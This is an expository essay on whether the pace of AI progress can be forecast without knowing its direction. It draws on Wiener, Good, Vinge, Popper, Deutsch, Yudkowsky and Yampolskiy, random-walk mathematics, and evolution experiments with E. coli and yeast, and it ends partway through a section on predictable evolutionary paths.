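# Can the Pace of AI Development Be Forecast When Its Direction Cannot?

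## What does it mean to predict a rate but not a direction?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict how fast the technology will change and what it will change into. Doubts about both kinds of prediction go back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Its subtitle reads, "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers."

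Wiener's subtitle contains two claims. "Unforeseen strategies" refers to what the machine comes to do, and "rates that baffle" refers to the pace. Either claim could be true without the other, and he had different evidence for each.

Wiener's example for form was a checkers program from IBM. A simple game-playing machine gives a numerical weight to each of several features of a position, such as the pieces won or lost and their mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and then plays with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machine could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the features but had not foreseen the tactics or the specific weights.

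Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that, breakdowns aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Both men can be right. Samuel was talking about where the machine's behavior comes from, while Wiener was talking about whether anybody could have described it beforehand, which is what matters to a forecaster. A programmer can write every rule of a system without being able to list the moves that follow.

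Wiener's evidence on pace is that machines act faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. He compares this to a driver who reacts only once the car has hit the wall. This is a serious worry about control, but it doesn't make the rate unpredictable, because a process can be too fast to follow and still be regular. His best example, the checkers machine, has a roughly known pace despite its unknown form. In a single passage, Wiener gives a figure for its rate of learning, 10 to 20 hours, and says its tactics might be "quite unforeseen".

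Wiener also reported a forecast from friends who worked on chess programs. They expected a machine to reach master level in 10 to 25 years; Wiener, who was no chess expert, declined to give a date himself. The first machine to reach that level was Belle, from Bell Laboratories, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which gives its rating as 2250 by October 1983. A Computer History Museum catalogue entry, *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982), dates the master's rating to 1982. Belle therefore reached master level 22 or 23 years after the forecast, within the predicted range. A single forecast with a fifteen-year range is weak evidence, but Wiener's friends made it before anyone knew how to build such a machine.

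### Two later versions

The British statistician I. J. Good was more willing to name dates. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines would be transforming science by 1978. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and that it would probably contain a vast artificial neural network. But he declined to predict how the machines designed by that machine would work, asking, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He said only that the pace after that point would be explosive, which he had defined in 1962 as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science.

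Good thought people could reasonably guess when the first machine would arrive and what form it would take, but not what form its successors would take. His record counts against the assumption that pace is easier to predict than direction. Both of his dates were wrong, but his guess about neural networks was broadly right, although he also imagined tiny radio transmitters linking the artificial neurons.

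In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive but deliberately left its form open. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and based this largely on the "amazingly steady" improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He listed four possible forms (computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain) and counted this variety as a further reason for confidence that the event would happen. He thought that whatever set it off would probably surprise even the researchers responsible.

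Vinge gave up on predicting either the rate or the direction of progress after the event, when "our models must be discarded". He expected progress to be much more rapid, but could offer only analogies for what might happen a month or two, or a day or two, later. His date for the event was also conditional. If the brain turned out to have vastly more computing capacity than most people supposed, he expected hardware progress to level off early in the 21st century and thought the event might never come.

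Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the strong forms of these views conflict. Extending a smooth curve of technology past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does, contradicts both the claim that nothing can be predicted beyond that arrival and the claim that progress will then speed up. Yudkowsky illustrated the case for total unpredictability with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because you would have to play as well as it did to know where it would move. But a spectator who could not predict its moves could still have safely bet on it to beat a beginner.

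### Pace, form and endpoint

A forecast can concern pace, form or an endpoint. *Pace*, or rate, is how much a stated quantity changes per unit of time. *Form*, or direction, is which methods, designs and abilities appear, and in what order. An *endpoint* is a state that people expect development to reach, whatever the path or the date. When a beginner plays an expert, for example, the beginner's defeat is an endpoint, and one can be sure of it without knowing any of the moves or how long the game will last.

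Good and Vinge predicted dates, which depend on more than a rate. Predicting a date requires a threshold on some scale, an estimate of how far away it is, and a pace at which the gap closes. A forecaster can get the pace exactly right and still miss the date by decades because the threshold was further away than it looked. Vinge's worry about the capacity of the brain concerned this kind of error.

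Pace and form can each be known or unknown, which gives four combinations. A passenger on a reliable train knows both the route and the speed. A family having a house built knows roughly what form the work will take, since the foundations come before the walls and the walls before the roof, but can't reliably predict the moving date. Nobody knows what the next playground craze will be or how quickly it will spread. The fourth combination, a known pace with an unknown form, matters most here. A regular reader of a daily newspaper can predict fairly accurately how many pages will arrive over the next month, but has very little idea what will be printed on them.

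The newspaper may seem like an unfair example because an editor decides how many pages it has. There is a clearer example in which nobody decides anything.

### A hundred steps in random directions

Suppose a walker takes 100 steps, each one unit long and in a random direction that doesn't depend on the steps before. *Densities of short uniform random walks in higher dimensions* (Borwein, Straub and Vignat, 2015) recounts that Karl Pearson first studied such walks, in the plane, and had in mind mosquitoes that migrate one step after each breeding cycle. Nobody can predict in which direction from the starting point the walker will end up. How accurately one can predict the distance depends on the number of dimensions, meaning the number of independent ways in which the walker's position can change. A position in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 numbers.

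Write n for the number of steps, d for the number of dimensions, X₁ to Xₙ for the steps themselves and R for the final distance from the start. Squaring the sum of the steps gives:

R² = n + 2 × (the sum of Xᵢ·Xⱼ over all pairs of different steps)

The n comes from the squared lengths of the steps, which are all 1. The term Xᵢ·Xⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two steps, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways. This term averages zero when the directions are random, so R² averages n in any number of dimensions.

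The spread around that average is where the dimensions come in. A unit step has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the square of any one coordinate averages 1/d. The cosine between two random steps behaves like one such coordinate, measured along the other step, and therefore has variance 1/d. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, their cosines are uncorrelated, and the factor of 2 becomes 4 in the variance. Hence:

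Var(R²) = 4 × n(n−1)/2 × 1/d = 2n(n−1)/d

The general formula for even moments in *Some properties of even moments of uniform random walks* (Hare and McKay, 2015) leads to the same expression.

For 100 steps in 1,000 dimensions, the variance of R² is 2n(n−1)/1,000 = 19,800/1,000 = 19.8, and its standard deviation is about 4.45. Near R = 10, R² changes about 20 times as much as R, so the distance R is about 10 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. About 95% of walks end between 9.6 and 10.4 units from the start.

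In two dimensions, R² has a variance of 9,900 and a standard deviation of 99.5, almost as large as its mean of 100. The middle 95% of walks end between about 1.6 and 19 units away. The chance of finishing within one unit of the start is exactly 1 in 101, by a theorem of Kluyver's that Borwein and colleagues discuss. So neither the direction nor the distance is predictable in two dimensions.

Having many dimensions makes the distance of a random walk predictable and its direction very hard to guess. Two random steps are almost always nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance after n unit steps is close to the square root of n. In the plane, a forecaster who names a compass bearing at random has a one in four chance of being within 45 degrees of the true direction. In 1,000 dimensions, a direction named at random will almost always be within four degrees of a right angle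 to the true one, so it gives almost no information about where the walk went.

### What the result depends on

The distance is predictable mainly because there are so many dimensions, but the steps also have to be stable in size. If one of the 100 steps is 30 units long instead of 1, the walker ends up about 32 units away instead of 10, and a forecaster who did not foresee the long step is wrong by a factor of three. If step sizes vary, there have to be many steps, each small relative to the total, so that the variation averages out. Good's machine that designs better machines would be a case of steps that grow as the walk goes on. The steps also have to be independent. If each step tends to keep some of the previous heading, with an average cosine of one half between neighbors, the distance is about 17, and if all the steps point the same way, it is 100. A forecaster can allow for a known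 dependence, but the forecast can fail if nobody has noticed the dependence or if it changes partway through.

This example shows only that even total ignorance of the direction is not by itself a reason to give up on predicting the distance. It doesn't show that AI research resembles such a walk. For one thing, researchers pursue goals, which makes the steps lean one way and the direction partly predictable.

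Even for the walk, a claim of predictability can be checked only if it specifies the quantity being predicted. The length of the path is exactly 100 in any number of dimensions, but knowing this is useless, much like knowing how many hours a laboratory will work next year. The distance from the start is about 10. Suppose that before the walk in 1,000 dimensions, somebody marks a goal 10 units from the start. After 100 steps, the walker will be about 14 units from the goal, farther away than at the beginning. The total amount of change was predictable, but none of it was progress toward the goal. Similarly, a smooth curve of overall AI progress may not show when AI will acquire a particular ability.

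A forecaster also has to state how precise the forecast is. A forecast of "10, to the nearest whole unit" is right in about 97 walks out of 100, while a forecast of "10.0, to the nearest tenth" is right in fewer than 20.

The forecast horizon, or how far ahead the forecast looks, also matters. The walker's distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 10 units after 100 steps and about 20 after 400. Extending a straight line from the first 100 steps would give 40. Converting steps into years also requires knowing how many steps there are in a year. Wiener described a related difficulty with machines trained for push-button war. He thought the techniques would change so much that experience would be out of date by the time anyone had gathered enough to learn from. A forecaster with a long horizon needs a long record and has to judge how much of it still applies.

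Vinge's 1993 forecast meets two of these three requirements. It has a horizon (12 to 37 years) and a level of detail (a 25-year window), but it lacks a measured quantity. Vinge gave no test for greater-than-human intelligence, so when the window closes in 2030, two people looking at the same machines could disagree about whether he was right.

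## Is there a reason in principle why the direction cannot be predicted?

Good would not guess what principles his ultraintelligent machine would devise, and Vinge expected existing models to fail once greater-than-human intelligence arrived. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that no forecaster could do better, however well informed. Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science, based his argument on the nature of discovery. Vinge, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy based theirs on the difficulty of predicting a mind more intelligent than one's own.

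### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

Popper summarized his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his word for theories that claim to find laws of history and to foretell its course from them, and Marxism was his main example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

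1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

Only the first three steps matter to someone forecasting a technology, and the argument depends mostly on the second. Popper's short reason for that step was that if knowledge grows, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a formal one. He said it showed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods (quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*). He published the proof in 1982.

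McDonough finds the first step ambiguous because it mentions human knowledge in general, while the second step covers only scientific knowledge. He uses this gap to defend Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who relied on an intuitive sense of how civilizations live and die. This defense is of little use for AI, where the knowledge in question is mostly scientific.

The second step is true, but partly because of how Popper defines future knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that he defines it as knowledge that people will have and that we lack. It follows that we have none of it now, but not that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right, but hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions.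 The writer would bet that the future holds plenty of surprises, but that bet is based on past surprises, so it isn't the strictly logical result that Popper claimed.

The third step goes too far if it means that nothing about "the future course of history" can be predicted, because people can know some of the future without knowing all of it. The Mises Wire article mentions in passing that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Popper's argument rules out knowing early how to build a future machine, but not foreseeing what it will be able to do, so forecasters could still predict part of the direction.

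Popper's argument has even less to do with pace, because none of its steps concerns how often discoveries come or how large their effects are. He was attacking people who claimed to know where history was going, and some of them claimed much less about its speed. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, reports that the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin thought Marxists could predict the direction of social processes but not their timing, because they did not know how fast those processes moved.

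Suppose a computer is calculating digits of pi that nobody has calculated before. Neither the computer nor its owner can predict the next digit before the calculation reaches it, which is the situation Popper described. The owner can still predict how many digits the computer will produce by Friday, and that about a tenth of them will probably be sevens. Research is much less uniform than this, but the example shows that a proof that we can't predict the content of future results isn't also a proof that we can't predict their number.

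Popper himself thought it extremely likely that the growth of knowledge would go on strongly influencing history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He was predicting the size of an effect while insisting that nobody could know its content. He also wrote in the 1957 preface that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction. As an example of what the argument allows, McDonough describes an economist who predicts that, after certain tax cuts, the economy will grow by 2 to 3% over the next 12 months. That growth rate depends partly on new knowledge. McDonough would not trust such a forecast 10 years ahead, let alone 50.

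### Deutsch's stronger version

The physicist David Deutsch has taken Popper's argument further. In *Against Bayesianism*, he told the podcaster Joe Walker that somebody forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could be a source of energy. Anyone who predicted nuclear power would already have had the idea, which contradicts the assumption that nobody had it.

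Deutsch then supposes that someone had told the forecaster about nuclear power. The forecaster might have concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel after the middle of the century and that there would be no global warming. This would have been wrong, because the forecaster still could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy. Knowing about a discovery in advance may be useless or even misleading if the forecaster doesn't also know how people will respond to it.

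According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch uses "prediction" only for conclusions drawn from present knowledge and calls other claims about the future "prophecy". He makes a stronger claim in a passage of the book quoted in *The Unknowable Future*, on the personal website noah's notes. He writes that if new knowledge is going to affect something significantly, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome". This would rule out forecasting the pace of AI development as well as its direction.

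His example from 1900 doesn't support such a broad claim. Someone then couldn't have predicted nuclear power without having the idea of it, but could have predicted that physicists would make some important discovery by 1950 without knowing what it would be. Probabilities are sometimes easy to give, too. Mathematicians will almost certainly publish a new theorem next year, even though that depends entirely on creating new knowledge.

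Deutsch's deeper reason for his refusal is that, like Popper, he rejects induction, the practice of inferring future cases from past ones. He told Walker that the future is "never like the past". On this view, a long record of discoveries doesn't support a forecast unless somebody can explain why the record should continue. A forecaster of pace can accept this requirement and try to provide such an explanation.

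### Predicting a stronger player

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument from superior intelligence with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its every move could make those moves and play as well as it did. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about making advanced AI safe, calls this Vinge's Principle.

The reasoning is valid, but it shows only that a person without a computer's help cannot predict every move exactly. Arbital allows an exception for very simple, closed games. A machine will not surprise a person who already knows the best play at noughts and crosses. Even in chess, a weaker player may predict most of a stronger player's moves.

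*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a rough idea of how well a weaker player can predict a stronger one. In its experiment, the chess program Stockfish played 100 games against itself, stopping each after 20 moves, and then chose the best next move under different limits on how many positions it could examine. Above about half a million positions, doubling the limit changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time, so the weaker version would have correctly predicted about 95% of the moves of a version with twice its limit. A person facing an unfamiliar kind of player should expect to do worse, since these two versions are the same program and judge positions in the same way. The remaining 5% also matters a great deal, as the paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of the time.

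When a strong chess player faces a much weaker one, as when Deep Blue plays a beginner, we can be nearly certain who will win but not which moves they will play. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises* called this "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", a line quoted in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). In another essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he is too weak a player to tell Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger must therefore make a difference to the results he expects, such as who would win a match between the two.

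In a thought experiment from Arbital, you play chess against Deep Blue and, at each turn, write down a probability for every move it could make. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought very unlikely, you suspect that it has found something you missed, and you become more pessimistic about your chances. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably blundered, and you become more optimistic.

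These beliefs can coexist only because nobody has the computing power to follow the probabilities through every possible continuation of the game. You forecast the result from knowing that Deep Blue searches for a win and RandomBlue doesn't, not from adding up your forecasts of the moves.

But knowing which player is stronger, even if it lets you predict the winner, isn't enough to predict how long the game will last. For that, you would need a record of how long earlier games between similarly matched players lasted, preferably a few hundred of them, though you still wouldn't need to know any of the moves. Similarly, an argument that AI will eventually surpass people at some task doesn't help you predict when it will.

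The endpoint is also only as certain as the judgment that one side is stronger. During the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote about games that looked even to human players until the machine won. In a note above the article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he conceded that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated what he wrote. If stronger programs do win this way, their pace is harder to judge, because spectators who measured a program's progress by looking at the board would see a level game until near the end.

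Vinge's Principle applies only when forecasters are predicting something smarter than they are. As long as people decide which AI methods to try, forecasting AI research means predicting other people, so the principle is no obstacle. It becomes an obstacle to the extent that AI systems with better judgment than the forecaster make those decisions.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy generalized the chess argument to superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. He set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions such a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the system's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so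 no such person can exist.

The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Someone with an identical copy of Deep Blue, with the same settings and the same time to think, might predict its moves by running the copy. They could also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue, but we wouldn't call them a great chess player. The proof therefore needs to exclude people who have that kind of help.

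The word "consistently" also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Yampolskiy's result rules out only predicting every decision correctly, so a forecaster who was right 999 times in 1,000 would not contradict it. He accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and says that unpredictability limits how well it can work, but the proof doesn't give the limit. He suggests that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but only as a simple heuristic.

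His paper also collects other people's views on what would stay predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom could forecast this pace without knowing anything about the spacecraft, because physics limits the speed of any design. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly argued that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures.

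Yampolskiy's most useful example for a forecaster of pace is the work of Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a simpler set of rules could sometimes still reproduce the large-scale behavior without the small details, but they did not show that this works for every complicated process.

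*Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives a smaller example, which starts with the number 0.5 and repeatedly squares it and subtracts 1.9. The paper treats the number as a position in meters and each repetition as one second. An error of a ten-billionth of a meter in the starting position spoils the forecast after about 49 seconds, and measuring a million times more accurately extends this only to 74 seconds. After that, the exact path can't be forecast, but the position always stays between −2 and 2. The error also grows at a fairly regular rate, which the paper's two times imply is about tenfold every four seconds.

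### When the pace depends on the discovery

None of these arguments directly rules out a forecast of pace, but they do so indirectly if some discoveries matter far more than others. The pace then depends on which discoveries people make, so nobody can forecast it without knowing what those will be.

McDonough supports Popper with the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected the population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus was wrong about how the two growth rates would compare, and he could not have known what people would learn about growing food. The physicist Albert Michelson made a similar mistake in 1894, shortly before the development of relativity and quantum mechanics. As noah's notes recalls, he declared that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws.

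Both men allowed too little for discoveries they couldn't name. They could have allowed more without naming them, but they couldn't have worked out how much from Popper's argument. For that, they would have needed evidence of how often such discoveries had happened before and some reason to think the rate would continue.

How much a forecaster needs to know about future discoveries depends on the quantity being forecast. Deutsch's example is nuclear power. No nuclear power station supplied an electricity grid until 1954, so somebody forecasting in 1900 how much energy the world would use in 1950 could leave nuclear power out without making the forecast less accurate. Leaving it out of a forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 would matter much more, because coal and uranium can supply the same amount of electricity with very different emissions. When one discovery can substitute for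 another, a forecaster of the total has less need to know which one people will make.

The sizes of the discoveries matter too. Suppose they arrive independently, at an average of 100 per decade, and each adds one unit to some measure of progress. The total for a decade will be between about 80 and 120 units roughly 95% of the time. Now suppose one discovery in 100, on average, adds 100 units instead of one. The expected total rises to 199 units, but most of the uncertainty now comes from the number of large discoveries. There is a 37% chance of none, which gives a total of about 100 units, a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives about 200, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives about 300 or more.

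In general, if a forecaster expects N discoveries of varying size S, then:

standard deviation of the total = √(N × average of S²)

This is 10 units, or 10% of the expected total, in the first case and about 100 units, or 50%, in the second. The squaring gives rare, large discoveries most of the weight. The second forecaster knows how often discoveries come and what sizes they can be, but still can't say whether the decade will bring 100 units or 300.

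Under conditions like those for the random walk, a forecaster can therefore predict the pace of AI development without predicting its form. Many discoveries must contribute to the total, without a few dominating it, and the forecaster must be able to account for any effect they have on the rate of later discovery. Different discoveries must also be able to serve much the same purpose.

Popper also objected that people mistake trends for laws, and this bears on pace more directly than his argument about knowledge. Unlike a law, which holds universally, a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He gave technical progress as an example of such a trend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that long-range unconditional forecasts work only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", such as the solar system. AI research is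 not isolated, because it depends on outside money, chips and legislation, and it does not recur.

So a forecast of the pace of AI development has to be conditional. For example, a forecaster might predict that a stated measure will rise by a stated amount if spending and the supply of chips keep growing as they have. Popper allowed predictions of this form. Deutsch worries that forecasters can't know which of their conditions new knowledge will upset. He told Walker that even a prediction of the orbit of Mars is correct only if nothing intervenes.

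## Does biological evolution have a predictable pace and an unpredictable path?

Evolution in the wild doesn't meet Popper's conditions for long-range forecasting, but a laboratory experiment can come close. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and began giving them the same food every day. They had passed 80,000 generations by 2024, according to Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*. Biologists can compare the 12 populations to see which changes repeat and which don't, but they can't make the same comparison for a technology because it has only one history.

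### The pace of twelve populations

Each day researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply about 100-fold before the glucose runs out, which takes 6.6 doublings, so a year is roughly 2,400 generations. Every 75 days they freeze samples. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so a population can later compete against its distant ancestor.

These competitions are how the laboratory measures fitness. As Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe it, the experimenter mixes equal volumes of an evolved population and a reference strain, spreads a little of the mixture on a plate and counts the colonies, which are red for one competitor and white for the other. After the mixture has grown, the experimenter counts again. Allowing for dilution, fitness is:

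w = ln(final ÷ initial number of evolved bacteria) / ln(final ÷ initial number of reference bacteria)

If the evolved bacteria double six times while the ancestor doubles four times, w is 1.5.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the average fitness over the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations:

Curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

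Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves rise more and more slowly, but the first can never exceed 1.7007, while the power law has no upper limit. They are hard to tell apart early on. At 10,000 generations the first gives 1.49 and the power law gives 1.46. By a million generations they would be far apart, at 1.70 and 2.25.

The team also ran a *backtest*, which makes a forecast using only data from before some past date and compares it with what followed. They fitted both curves to shorter stretches of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, and extended them. The curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated later fitness, while the power law predicted it accurately. But whoever runs a backtest has usually seen the later data before choosing which curves to try, so forecasting data that don't exist yet is a harder test.

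Lenski and colleagues carried out that harder test with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between 50,000 and 60,000 generations, average fitness rose by 2.7%, while the power law had predicted 1.7% and the curve with a ceiling 0.5%. From 40,000 to 60,000 generations, a period that partly overlaps the data used for the fit, fitness rose by 5.1%, against predictions of 3.9% and 1.3%. The power law did much better than the curve with a ceiling, but it underestimated the gain over the longer period by nearly a quarter. Its forecast of the final level of fitness was only about 1% too low. A forecast can therefore look excellent or mediocre on the same data, depending on whether it is scored on the level or the rate.

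Individual populations also differed from the average. Over those 20,000 generations, one gained about 2.5% and another about 7.6%. Three of the nine populations in the test had evolved much higher mutation rates, and populations like these improved faster. Wiser's team had predicted this from a model of how beneficial mutations compete, but someone extending a curve from before the mutation rates rose would not have predicted it.

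### The population that learned to eat citrate

The 12 populations differ much more in their DNA than in their fitness. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito, 2018) summarizes the general finding from such experiments that identical organisms adapting to identical conditions often undergo different DNA changes, while their gains in fitness are highly reproducible. However, different populations in Lenski's experiment often have mutations in the same genes, even if the exact mutations differ.

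After about 30,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The medium had always contained citrate as well as glucose. The ability required many mutations in a fairly specific order, some of which had their effect only because of earlier ones. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that the citrate eaters took over their population and then diversified, and that after 30 years no other population had evolved the ability.

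This population was missing from the 2015 test of the power law. Lenski and colleagues left out three of the 12 populations, either because their bacteria no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably or because they had evolved to eat citrate, which rules out the standard competition used to measure the pace of adaptation. Excluding them was reasonable, but it means the successful forecast covers only populations that did not evolve to eat citrate, the most surprising change in the experiment.

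### Sixty-four founders

Lenski's populations all started from the same ancestor. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014), in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, tested whether the starting point matters. They grew 432 separate lines of baker's yeast from a single cell type for 250 generations, then picked 64 clones, each from a different line, with a wide range of fitness. These "founders" differed by a few mutations. The researchers started 10 new populations from each founder and let all 640 evolve for another 500 generations.

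Fitness rose by 6.6% on average, but the less fit founders' descendants improved more. The researchers divided the variance in the gain, meaning the differences between populations in how much they improved, into four parts:

| Source of the differences | After 250 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's starting fitness | 31% | 46% |
| Founder's particular mutations | 3% | 4% |
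| Chance during evolution | 49% | 29% |
| Measurement error | 17% | 21% |

A forecaster who knew only a founder's fitness could therefore have predicted almost half of the variation in the gain after 500 generations. Knowing which mutations the founder carried would have added very little. The forecast was better over the longer period because chance mattered less. It was still poor for a single population and worked well only for the average of the 10 populations from each founder.

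The researchers then sequenced the genomes of more than 100 of the evolved yeasts and found 1,150 new mutations, all but four of them unique. Twenty-four genes were mutated in three or more populations, when chance alone would have produced about four such genes. But yeasts from the same founder were no more likely to share mutated genes than yeasts from different founders.

The fitter founders seem to have improved more slowly because each useful mutation helps a fitter organism less. To test this, the researchers took three genes whose loss seemed to help and deleted each one in 18 strains. The fitter the strain, the less each deletion helped, and the benefit had almost disappeared in strains about 8% fitter than the original ancestor. Once fitness was accounted for, the strain's particular mutations made little difference. If the fitter founders had slowed because they had fewer useful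 mutations left to acquire, their descendants should have picked up fewer, but they picked up about as many as the others.

### Why a mutation helps less in a fitter organism

*Epistasis* means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues called their finding *global epistasis* because a mutation's effect seemed to depend on all the others together, through overall fitness, but they did not know the cause. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, showed that it can arise from many unrelated interactions between genes.

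In the simplest version of their argument, fitness depends on a large number of interactions, each of which either adds or subtracts one unit. A mutation reverses the sign of some fraction v of these interactions. In an organism of average fitness, half the interactions help and half harm, so the mutation adds about as much fitness as it removes. But natural selection favors organisms with more helpful interactions. In a fit organism, most interactions already help, so most of those the mutation reverses become harmful.

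Suppose there are 1,000 interactions and the mutation reverses 20 of them:

| Helpful interactions | Harmful interactions | Fitness above average | Average effect of the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | −8 |
| 700 | 300 | 400 | −16 |

In the second row, for instance, the mutation reverses on average 12 helpful interactions, which subtracts 24 units, and 8 harmful ones, which adds 16.

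A mutation may also have a benefit of its own that doesn't depend on other genes. If that benefit is 20 units, the mutation is worth 20 units on average in the first organism, 12 in the second and only four in the third. In general, with y for the organism's fitness, ȳ for the average over all possible genotypes and a for the mutation's own benefit:

average effect = a − 2v(y − ȳ)

A mutation's effect in any one organism depends on which 20 interactions it reverses. In this example, the effect typically differs from the average by eight or nine units, so it still depends largely on chance.

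This makes the total regular in a different way from the random walk in many dimensions, where chance effects average out but nothing corrects them. A population that gets lucky early is fitter, so its next mutations add less fitness, while an unlucky population gains more from its next ones, and the gap between them shrinks. In the yeast experiment, the differences in fitness between populations did get steadily smaller, while the populations kept accumulating different mutations.

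Reddy and Desai's theory also implies that mutations whose benefit falls more steeply with fitness should have more erratic effects. Among 91 mutations that other researchers had measured in yeast, this relationship explained about 42% of the variation in how erratic the effects were. The theory requires each mutation to have many independent interactions, and it can fail if one or two partner genes have very large effects. Five to 10 interactions may be enough, however. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) describes an experiment in which that many were enough to produce the trend of falling benefits, based on 875 of the 1,024 possible combinations of 10 yeast mutations that researchers built.

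Their review also lists exceptions. In one study of yeast with deleted genes, strains of similar fitness sometimes improved at different rates, depending on the missing gene's function. In another, the rule held among close relatives of the same *E. coli* strain but not between four very different strains, the most distant of which shared only 57% of their genes. Some pairs of beneficial mutations also help more together than separately.

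A smooth slowing curve is weak evidence for this or any other mechanism. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared models of Lenski's experiment and found that the slowing of fitness gains alone could barely distinguish them, even though some had no direct interactions between mutations. Putting the same mutation into different organisms, as the yeast researchers did, gives better evidence. So a forecaster may have a curve that has worked well so far without knowing why it works or what would make it fail.

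### When the path is easier to predict than the pace

Some evolution takes a predictable path. When a problem has one obvious solution, a forecaster can name it. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes eight yeast populations that grew with very little sulfate. Researchers sequenced two clones from each. Fifteen of the 16 clones had extra copies of the same gene, which makes a protein that brings sulfate into the cell, and the last had other changes in that gene.

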